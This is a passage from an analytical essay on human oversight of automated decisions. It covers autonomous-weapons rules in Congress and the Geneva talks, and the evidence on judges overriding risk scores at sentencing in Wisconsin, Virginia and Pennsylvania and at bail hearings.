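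For nuclear weapons, the committee went further and prohibited using AI for any decision to launch or detonate them, so a person must make that decision rather than merely have the power to intervene.

The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Without such records, nobody could work out how often Patriot crews had caught the computer's mistakes. A near miss in which an operator prevented an accident is a corrective override, so recording these cases would help to show what supervision achieves. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work as expected, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

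The committee approved its bill 18 to 9, but a Senate vote to begin debating it failed in July. In mid-November, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported that the House had passed its own version and that staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. Those negotiations were in their final stretch in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. No source reports whether the bill still includes the human-judgment clause.

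If Congress doesn't pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire, but the clause might well return. It largely follows a bill that Senator Jack Reed introduced with a fellow Democrat, Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee because the Democrats won the Senate in November.

### Judgment, control and the text adopted in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Much of the argument has been about the words *judgment* and *control*. A commander who thinks carefully about a time and place before switching on a weapon has exercised judgment. Whether she has control depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether she could foresee what the weapon would attack and whether anyone could stop it.

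Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", while the American directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". The government experts in Geneva have worked with a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the amount of human involvement to vary with the circumstances. That makes sense, since a gun defending a ship against missiles on the open sea doesn't need the same supervision as a drone hunting vehicles in a town. But it also makes violations harder to prove, because a state can always argue that the context called for less human involvement.

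The experts finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, the report they adopted describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

Human Rights Watch also lists what came out of the text, and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for weakening it. The final version no longer refers to:

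- the design and development of weapons;
- international law other than humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability and reliability;
- explainability and traceability.

Of the requirements for autonomous weapons, predictability, traceability and explainability matter most for human control. A commander cannot limit a weapon's use of force if she can't predict what it will do, and investigators cannot easily find out why it attacked a bus if it keeps no record of how it selected the target. Designers also largely determine how much control anyone will have. If they build a weapon without a radio link, no rule about its use will let an operator call it back.

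The American directive contains most of what was cut from the Geneva text, much of which the United States apparently didn't want in an international text. The directive covers design and development, and it requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. It also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, including traceability and reliability, to weapons. One likely reason for the difference is that the United States can rewrite or waive its own policy, whereas a treaty would be much harder to escape.

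### Two more years

The convention's members met again from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that draws on several news organisations, reports that the conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The 128 member countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years. The chair, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, said that some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". The members have not yet decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

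Thoeni had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States, in a paper of 4 November, had proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. The agreement adopts Thoeni's timetable but is closer to the American position on whether the instrument should be binding.

Diplomats who spoke to the *Guardian* described Russia as more obstructive than the United States. They accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates were looking for a consensus. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.

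Estimates of how many countries want a treaty vary. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention, or about 55% of its membership. Reuters put the number pressing for swift and binding rules at nearly 100. Press accounts also differ on France and Germany. The *Guardian* listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the military powers that preferred a non-binding agreement, while NPR put both in a group of 50 or more states that wanted binding rules agreed by a firm deadline. Both reports could be right, since a government can support negotiations in public and resist particular obligations in private.

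The International Committee of the Red Cross has ethical objections as well as legal ones. One of its legal advisers told Al Jazeera that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions raises "a fundamental ethical concern", which is close to the argument from dignity. Human Rights Watch says meaningful human control is urgently needed and considers the September text good enough to start negotiations on a new law.

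Decisions under this convention require the agreement of every member, so Russia or the United States can block a treaty in 2028, just as they could in 2026, even if a majority supports it.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's clause | Geneva text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human must be able to do | Exercise appropriate levels of judgment | The same, and also supervise, intervene and take manual control | Exercise the control and judgment needed to comply with the law |
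| Design and development | Covered | Covered | Cut |
| Explaining and tracing decisions | Required | Records of target-selection data and logic | Cut |
| Legal force | Pentagon policy, which it can change and partly waive | Law, if Congress passes it | None; a basis for further talks |

### Could anyone test a weapon against these standards?

Engineers can test some requirements easily. They can measure how long a weapon takes to stop after an order, and check that it stops attacking when it reaches the edge of its permitted area. They can also check whether an investigator could reconstruct an attack from its logs. But a weapon could pass all of these tests and still have an operator who never notices a mistake in time. Patriot's operators could abort an interceptor in flight, but they did not stop the one that killed the Tornado's crew.

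"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is hard to test because someone must first decide what is appropriate. The Pentagon makes that decision, runs the tests and approves the weapon. Outsiders can't easily check the result. When reporters asked about reviews under the directive, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

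The phrase "meaningful human control" is no more precise, but it usually means that people must understand a weapon and be able to direct and limit its use of force. A commander's understanding could be tested on a range. Before each trial, she would write down what she expects the weapon to attack and to leave alone. If it often surprised her, she didn't understand it well enough to control it, however carefully she chose the time and place. This test would work even for weapons that nobody can call back.

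An army could test how well people review nominated targets by adding schools to the list. For supervised weapons, testers could add simulated friendly aircraft or ambulances to an exercise and count how many mistaken and how many correct attacks the operators stop. Even with an excellent stop button, operators might let many mistaken attacks proceed and stop many correct ones.

The number of trials needed is a more serious obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 independent trials without an error. They can run most of these in simulation, but a simulation includes only the enemy tactics its programmers thought of. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram these weapons quickly, and each significant change may mean repeating some of the tests. If the Pentagon is in a hurry to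 deploy weapons, it will be tempted to run fewer tests.

No experiment can determine how many mistakes are acceptable or how many a supervisor should catch. The directive assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds for a weapon's risk and reliability, but it sets no threshold for the people supervising the weapon. The Pentagon could adopt one, for instance by refusing to field a weapon unless trained operators stop nine out of ten mistaken attacks in exercises without stopping too many correct ones.

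## Sentencing scores in Wisconsin, Virginia and Pennsylvania

A judge has far more time to check a machine's output than a Patriot crew had, and she can ignore a risk score. If the power to override a machine protects people from its mistakes anywhere, it should do so in court. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 American states where courts used risk scores at sentencing. Virginia, one of the 28, kept records detailed enough for them to work out how its score changed sentences and whether fewer people reoffended.

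### What a score contains and how the judge sees it

Most sentencing tools are checklists. Someone adds up points for facts that were more common among past offenders who reoffended, and the total is the risk score. Virginia's Sentencing Commission built its tool for nonviolent offenders from a sample of 1,500 cases, to predict who would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. The tool considers the type of offence, the defendant's criminal record, age and sex, and whether he is employed and married. A defendant under 30 gets 13 points for his age, while five or more earlier incarcerations as an adult add only 9.

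Wisconsin uses COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate, from 1 to 10, his risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which tools with only two inputs predicted as well as COMPAS, which has access to 136.

The usual measure of a tool's accuracy is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) gives 0.579 for Virginia's tool. Their own version, built with more data and a machine-learning method, reached only 0.591. Dyevre reports values from 0.57 to 0.75 among larger studies of sentencing tools. Virginia's figure is probably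 at the low end because its tool covers only low-level offenders, who are too similar for any tool to rank them well.

In Wisconsin, judges receive the COMPAS ratings attached to the presentence report. In Virginia, a prosecutor or probation officer fills in worksheets after the conviction, and the cover sheet shows the sentencing range recommended by the state's guidelines. Below the range is a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which whoever fills in the worksheets ticks if the score is low enough. A judge who wants to see the score has to look through the worksheets, and it shows only how the defendant ranks against others. Because the form doesn't include his probability of reoffending, she can't tell how often a ticked box is wrong.

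Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and lawyers have the score while they negotiate. A decision that looks like the judge's may therefore be partly the prosecutor's.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risks. The presentence report warned that risk scores are not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the court that the scores were factors in deciding the sentence. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the scores. He imposed six years of confinement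 and five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out his three arguments, each of which appeals to the constitutional right to due process:

1. A defendant has a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he can't check the accuracy of a secret formula.
2. He has a right to an individual sentence, and COMPAS only compares him with a group.
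3. A judge may not sentence him on the basis of his sex, which COMPAS takes into account.

The court rejected all three. In reply to the first, it noted that the report listed 21 questions with Loomis's answers, so he could correct any mistakes. He could see that it recorded 12 earlier arrests, for example. This was a safeguard against clerical errors, but if the number was right, he couldn't argue that the formula gave those arrests too much weight, because he didn't know what weight it gave them.

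On the second argument, the court agreed that a score which settled the sentence might violate due process, but it reasoned that a score used as one factor among several gives the judge more complete information. The court was relying on judges to override the score when it doesn't fit the defendant. It cited guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, which predicts that staff will disagree with a score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not capture. That prediction doesn't show that staff or judges will override the score in the right cases.

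The third argument failed because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignores sex will give inaccurate risk estimates for both. Loomis also hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex.

Wisconsin judges may therefore consider a COMPAS score, within limits. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether he can safely live in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

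- the maker has refused to disclose how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

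The limits are hard to apply consistently, because the court also lets judges use a low score as a reason to divert someone from prison, which is surely a decision about whether to imprison him. The warnings don't specify how wary a judge should be, so a judge who has read that COMPAS may overrate minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7 or a 4. Loomis's file already contained a warning, and both the prosecutor and the judge cited the score anyway.

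Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS was comparing defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Secrecy is a strong objection on the defendant's behalf, because publishing the formula would let him challenge the weights, but it is a weaker explanation of why judges can't evaluate a score. To learn how often the tool is wrong, a judge needs a study that follows local offenders and counts the errors, which researchers can do without seeing the formula. New York had done such a study and found the accuracy satisfactory. Virginia's checklist is public, but its judges still weren't told the odds.

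The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight", because he later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, but he said this while rejecting Loomis's challenge to the sentence, and nobody can rerun the hearing without the score. Justice Abrahamson, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, agreed with the result but added that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. This would help an appeal court spot a judge who has no other reasons, but not one who finds good reasons for a sentence that the score first suggested.

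### Virginia's 2025 statute

Some newer laws explicitly require a human decision-maker. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make each criminal justice decision from pre-trial release to parole, and prohibits making any "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants can challenge a tool's output in any way the law permits. The statute applies to any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, which arguably includes a points checklist.

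The sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said his bill would prevent over-reliance on AI tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). Earlier drafts were closer to that aim. The bill as introduced in the Virginia General Assembly defined "human oversight" as a process in which a qualified person reviews and approves the tool's output. The version that passed the House, which VPAP (2025) summarises, prohibited using a recommendation as the "sole basis" for a decision. The final law contains neither phrase, and a judge who accepted every recommendation without scrutiny would apparently comply.

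The statute also doesn't require the written warnings or separate reasons that *Loomis* does. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Authorized Use of Artificial Intelligence in Virginia’s Judicial System*, which applies to the courts' own staff, does not authorise AI systems that decide without a human. This rule also covers who makes the decision, but not how much weight the tool gets.

Virginia's judges already had the final say over sentences when the state introduced its risk score in 2002, so their record is a fair guide to what a law requiring human override can achieve.

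### What happened when Virginia added a box

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, the state wanted courts to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The Sentencing Commission chose a cutoff that identified the 25% with the lowest scores, and courts across the state began using the tool in July 2002. It applied to defendants with drug, theft or fraud convictions and no history of violent crime, if the guidelines recommended jail or prison. The tool recommended diversion for those who scored below the cutoff. This usually meant probation, though someone facing more than a year in prison might get a shorter jail term instead.

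Judges followed the recommendation in 44% of cases. Declining it was easy because the ticked box only widened the range of sentences that complied with the guidelines. Virginia judges have to give written reasons for departing from the guidelines, but a judge who ignored the box and kept to the original range had nothing to explain. Roughly 30% of apparently eligible cases had no completed risk form. Some of these cases may not have been eligible, but the Commission's staff told Stevenson and Doleac that courts were more likely to skip the form when the prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence.

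Judges also diverted 16% of defendants who scored above the cutoff. The gap between 44% and 16% exaggerates the influence of the box, since judges would probably have been more lenient to people with short criminal records anyway. Stevenson and Doleac isolated its influence by comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoff. The two groups were similar in age, race, recent convictions and recommended sentence, but only those below the cutoff had the box ticked. Although judges declined most of the box's recommendations, defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be in jail or prison as a result of their sentence, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

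A tool can change individual sentences without changing the total. To measure the net effect, the researchers calculated how much outcomes changed among eligible defendants between the two years before July 2002 and the two years after, then subtracted the change among ineligible defendants over the same period. This removes the effect of anything else that altered sentencing, provided it affected both groups equally.

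The tool did not reduce incarceration. In one version of the calculation in the appendix, the incarceration rate rose by 1 percentage point and sentences became about 4% longer, though both changes could be due to chance. In their working paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. The longer sentences are surprising because the state had designed the tool only to make sentences more lenient. Nothing on the form recommended a harsher sentence, but judges apparently counted an empty box against the defendant.

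The opposite happened with a separate score for sex offenders. The score could only raise the top of the recommended range, by 50%, 100% or 300%, and defendants just above the first threshold got sentences about 34% longer. But across all rape cases, the incarceration rate fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Judges told the researchers that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a second opinion to cite in their own defence. This is only a hypothesis, and there were few rape cases. If the hypothesis is right, a score can change a sentence without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

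### Why reoffending did not fall

The tool shifted some prison time from low scorers to high scorers, which should have prevented a few crimes, but reoffending did not fall. In the appendix, the share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, from about 19%. That rise may be due to chance, but the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

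A plausible explanation is that the tool is not much more accurate than a coin toss at telling similar offenders apart, so judges may have learned little from it that they didn't already know. They also seem to have relied on it less over time. Prison could also have cancelled out the benefit of locking up those at highest risk by making people more likely to reoffend, but the researchers tested this with the same cutoff and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years.

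Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs that judges were correcting the tool's mistakes when they declined a recommendation by building a second risk score from the court records. If judges were spotting risks that the official tool had missed, the second score might have helped to predict when they would deviate, but it did not. The test can't detect information that never reaches the records, such as a defendant's remorse or a threat he made in the corridor. The correction rate *c* in the first section's formula remains unknown because of the selective labels problem, which also affects bail decisions.

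### Leniency to the young

The clearest pattern in the judges' overrides was leniency toward young defendants. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation, and the table compares these simulations with what judges did.

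| Change after Virginia adopted the tool | What judges did | If they had followed every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Incarceration rate of eligible defendants | No detectable change | Down 19 points if no low scorer goes to jail; down 7 if those facing prison get a year in jail instead |
| Incarceration rate of under-23s, relative to older defendants | Up 4 points | Up 15 points |
| Sentence length of under-23s, relative to older defendants | Up about 12% | Up by about half |
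| Incarceration rate of Black defendants, relative to white | No detectable change | Up 3.7 points in one simulation, but not in others |

Young defendants fared worse after the tool was introduced than before, but much better than they would have if judges had always followed it. Defendants with low scores, as a group, would have benefited if judges had always followed the tool.

Whether the leniency was a mistake depends on what sentences are for. A man of 20 is more likely to offend again within three years than a man of 45 who has committed the same theft and has the same record. If the aim is to prevent crime and the state has one free cell, the judge should jail the younger man. Jailing the older man instead would be a harmful override.

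A judge might instead want to punish each man as much as he deserves. People of 20 tend to be more impulsive than people of 45 and more easily led by their friends, so the younger man is arguably less to blame. If the two sentences differ, his should be the lighter one. His age makes him both more dangerous and less culpable, but his score reflects only the danger.

The judges' leniency toward young defendants has precedent in law. Every American state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several provide for more lenient treatment of young adults. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also recognised that sentences serve purposes other than preventing new offences, and quoted scholars who warn against using risk to give people more time than they morally deserve. Stevenson and Doleac reasonably conclude that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges make prediction errors,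 since a judge who releases a 19-year-old may know that he is a bad risk.

Harmful overrides are therefore hard to count, because a recommendation can rest on an accurate forecast of reoffending and still be the wrong punishment. But some of the young people whom judges released went on to commit crimes that a jail sentence would have prevented, and their victims might reasonably ask who decided to take that risk. A legislature could settle the matter openly, for example by removing age from the checklist, but the tool would then predict less accurately.

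### Different sentences for the same score

Culpability can't justify every departure from the score. The appendix compares defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, and adjusts for the researchers' own estimate of their risk. Defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, and Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others. Legitimate factors missing from court records may explain part of the racial gap, but no theory of punishment treats race as a reason for a longer sentence.

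The score itself also favoured white defendants, though it did not include race. They were 11 percentage points more likely to qualify as low-risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence, mainly because of differences in earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marriage. Even so, the working paper found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, probably because judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly without it too. The estimate is imprecise and does not rule out a relative increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences.

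The results were worse among the judges who responded most to the ticked box, where Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants' after the tool was introduced. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were less lenient to them than to white defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac describe this analysis as exploratory, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

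A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions fits much of this. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), low-risk offenders got markedly less jail time, but judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The first result is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that total jail time did not fall, because they also found shorter sentences for low scorers, offset by longer sentences for high scorers.

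Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked practising judges to sentence defendants in written case descriptions. According to Stevenson and Doleac, risk assessments widened the gap between richer and poorer defendants, possibly because they brought to mind stereotypes about poor people. The size of the effect in court could be quite different, because the judges in the experiment heard no lawyers and sent no real person to jail. Still, the result suggests that judges may read the same kind of information differently depending on whom it describes. They may use their discretion to interpret a crude score in line with their own prejudices rather than simply to soften it.

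### The tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Pennsylvania's judges protected defendants from the state's sentencing tool by not using it. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state's courts introduced early in the pandemic to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. Most of the judges ignored the tool. Some did not know that their courts were meant to be using it, and one did not know how its recommendation would arrive.

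Algorithm aversion only partly explains why judges dismissed the score. Some worried about racial bias or resented the idea of a formula, and one told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But most wanted more data when passing sentence, and even those who liked risk scores in general dismissed this one.

They had good reason to. After years of public protest, the state's Sentencing Commission had removed the most controversial features, including the display of the risk score. It left only a suggestion that the judge order "additional information" on low- and high-risk defendants, usually a presentence report. In many counties, these reports contained little that the judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. They could also take 60 days, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a report meant to help him avoid jail. One judge refused to keep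 people locked up for eight more weeks because of a computer program, which looks like a sensible override.

Interviews with 23 people can't establish how every judge in Pennsylvania behaved, but the Sentencing Commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect. The legislature ordered the tool in 2010, and developing it took most of a decade. Pruss thinks such tools waste money and give the false impression that the state is doing something about mass incarceration, and she sees her study as support for abolishing them. Her argument is persuasive for Pennsylvania's tool, but her findings count less clearly against a tool like Virginia's, which did change sentences. The objection to Virginia's tool is that it changed sentences without reducing incarceration or crime.

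### Whether "advisory only" protects defendants

Keeping the scores advisory protects some defendants from some errors. If Virginia's score had been binding, many more young offenders would have gone to jail because of their age. A defendant whose circumstances have changed since his last conviction can also ask the judge to take that into account. These are the benefits claimed for individual judgment, and a binding score would remove them.

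But defendants need protection from bad overrides as well as bad scores. Suppose a woman is convicted of a minor fraud, and her score is low enough that the form recommends probation. In Virginia, the judge was more likely than not to decline that recommendation, and didn't have to explain why. A binding recommendation would have been safer for her. The form also put defendants just above the cutoff at a disadvantage. It recommended nothing against them, but they could still get longer sentences because their forms had no tick recommending probation. Judges don't have to follow an advisory score, but calling it advisory doesn't limit how much it influences them.

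The word also makes that influence hard to challenge. Loomis lost partly because his judge said the score had made no difference. A judge could support such a claim by writing down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, so that any later change would be visible. Neither *Loomis* nor Virginia's 2025 law requires this.

Virginia could also protect low-risk defendants by requiring judges to give written reasons for jailing someone the tool recommended for diversion, as they already must when they depart from the guidelines. A defendant could dispute a reason such as "He has failed on probation twice," and a researcher could check it. Judges could still show mercy to a 19-year-old with a high score.

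## Judges' overrides of bail recommendations

Bail hearings give better evidence about judges' overrides than sentencing does, because a bail judge has a narrower job. A sentencing judge, as in Virginia, may knowingly be lenient to someone who is likely to reoffend. In some American courts, a bail judge only has to predict how the defendant will behave before trial. By law, she must release him unless he is too likely to miss court or commit another crime, and court records later show whether he did either.

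However, the records can only show this for defendants who went free.

### The missing outcomes

It is hard to compare judges with an algorithm because the data don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the difficulty to using data from the same decision system that researchers want to improve.

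Court records alone don't show whether judges' overrides of a bail algorithm are useful, because they don't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm would release 1,000 defendants with low risk scores. Judges release 800 of them, and 120 (15%) commit *misconduct*, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. If the judges had no good reason to jail the other 200, about 15% of those would also have committed misconduct if released, so the algorithm's overall rate would have been 15% too and the overrides were useless. The overrides would have been valuable if the judges had noticed warning signs that the score leaves out. The rate among the 200 might then have been 40%, which would have raised the algorithm's overall rate to 20%.

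Researchers can avoid much of this problem where defendants get whichever judge is on duty. Over hundreds of cases, a strict judge and a lenient one will then see similar people. The lenient judge releases many defendants whom the strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour after release shows how risky such people are.

Dyevre describes an influential study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that used this method. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%. But the researchers built the algorithm afterwards, so the judges were not overriding it.

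### Sixty-two judges in one city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analysed 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, heard between October 2016 and March 2020 by 62 judges who had an algorithm's advice.

Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended jail for the roughly 16% of defendants who scored 6 on the second scale, and release for everyone else. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant had a telephone, and sometimes a pretrial officer's warning that the defendant might be dangerous. Judges generally based their decisions on this report. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from the jail.

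The researchers counted an override whenever the outcome differed from the recommendation. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for jail. Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations. This definition of an override is rather broad because it counts defendants as jailed if they couldn't pay the money bail the judge set. Judges may have expected some of the 12% to go free.

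A judge may also override an algorithm because she is stricter than its designers, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. To separate strictness from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead. They did this in four steps:

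1. Take all defendants with scores below a certain cutoff.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of these defendants she released, and what share of the released ones committed misconduct.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives the expected misconduct rate if everyone below the cutoff had gone free.
4. Repeat for other cutoffs, to cover the range of the judges' release rates.

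Many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the third step extends the line only a short way, which limits the speculation involved.

### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. This is a substantial difference, since the average rate was about 16%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants.

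The lottery result is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. Individual judges' results were too noisy to grade reliably, so the shares were estimated by assuming that judges' true performance follows a bell curve. Another method gave a similar figure of 92%.

The differences between judges seem to reflect skill as well as luck. If the estimated misconduct rate among a judge's defendants was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of her cases, it was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

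Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the algorithm at existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. They also claim that if judges released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would fall from 15.9% to about 14.7%, although total misconduct would rise. Judges release about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 132 of those commit misconduct. If they released all 1,000, about 147 would. The extra 170 people would account for only 15 of these, a rate of about 9%, which suggests that judges were jailing safer people than they released. This isn't certain, because the 14.7% could be off by two percentage points in either direction.

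In the first section's terms, most judges in this city made more harmful overrides than corrective ones, or made mistakes that were more serious than the ones they fixed. The study measures the net effect of these overrides and does not give separate values for *c* and *h*.

### What the better judges did with the file

To find out what set the better judges apart, the researchers divided the 62 into two groups. They put a judge in the stronger group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This standard is generous, so the group probably includes some judges who did worse. Even so, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

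The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. The two groups did not differ noticeably in experience, political party or legal training, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. Both groups responded in much the same way to the facts the algorithm used, such as a defendant's criminal record.

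Weaker judges were more reluctant than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact was very useful for predicting misconduct. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though such a charge did predict misconduct.

The researchers then built a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. It did better than the weaker judges but worse than the stronger ones. According to Dyevre, Kleinberg and colleagues similarly found that a model trained to copy judges did better than the judges. A likely reason is that the copy reproduces a judge's habits but not her reactions to irrelevant details.

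One such reaction followed hearings in which a different defendant was charged with homicide or another serious violent crime allegedly committed while on pretrial release. The judge had usually not released that person, but the share of defendants released still fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no detectable change. The release rate fell by about 10 points for non-white defendants and negligibly for white ones. The misconduct rate did not detectably improve.

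The two groups also set different conditions for release, even for defendants with the same scores:

| Condition | Stronger judges compared with weaker ones |
|---|---|
| Money bail | 9.9 percentage points less often |
| Pretrial supervision | 12.8 points more often |
| Drug or alcohol conditions | 9.3 points more often |
| No contact with the victim | 7.2 points more often |

If conditions such as drug treatment or supervision prevent misconduct, some of the stronger judges' advantage came from helping defendants behave rather than from better predicting who would. That would still be a reason to value those judges, especially since the algorithm recommends only release, check-ins or jail, but it would not show that they were better at spotting the algorithm's errors.

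In a survey of 28 of the judges, the lower-performing judges said they gave more weight to race, while the higher-performing judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. The sample is too small to prove much, but the responses fit the pattern in the court records.

### Could the judges have had other aims?

The results depend on the estimate of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If the analysis ignored the random assignment of judges, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. In a more cautious analysis, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and considered best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

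A second possible problem is that a judge who seems bad at predicting misconduct may simply care more about preventing violence than about missed court dates. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, with similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

A willingness to accept more misconduct in return for treating racial groups more equally doesn't explain why some judges were inaccurate. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, but the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps. Favouritism towards the young or those facing minor charges doesn't explain the inaccuracy either, because at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group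 the researchers examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

These checks can detect a judge's aims only if they show up in the records. A judge might release a woman because nobody else can look after her children. If she then missed court, her release would lower the judge's measured accuracy in the study. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so by that standard the release would be a harmful override. Some people would still think the decision was right because they disagree with the law.

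### The score and the recommendation in Kentucky

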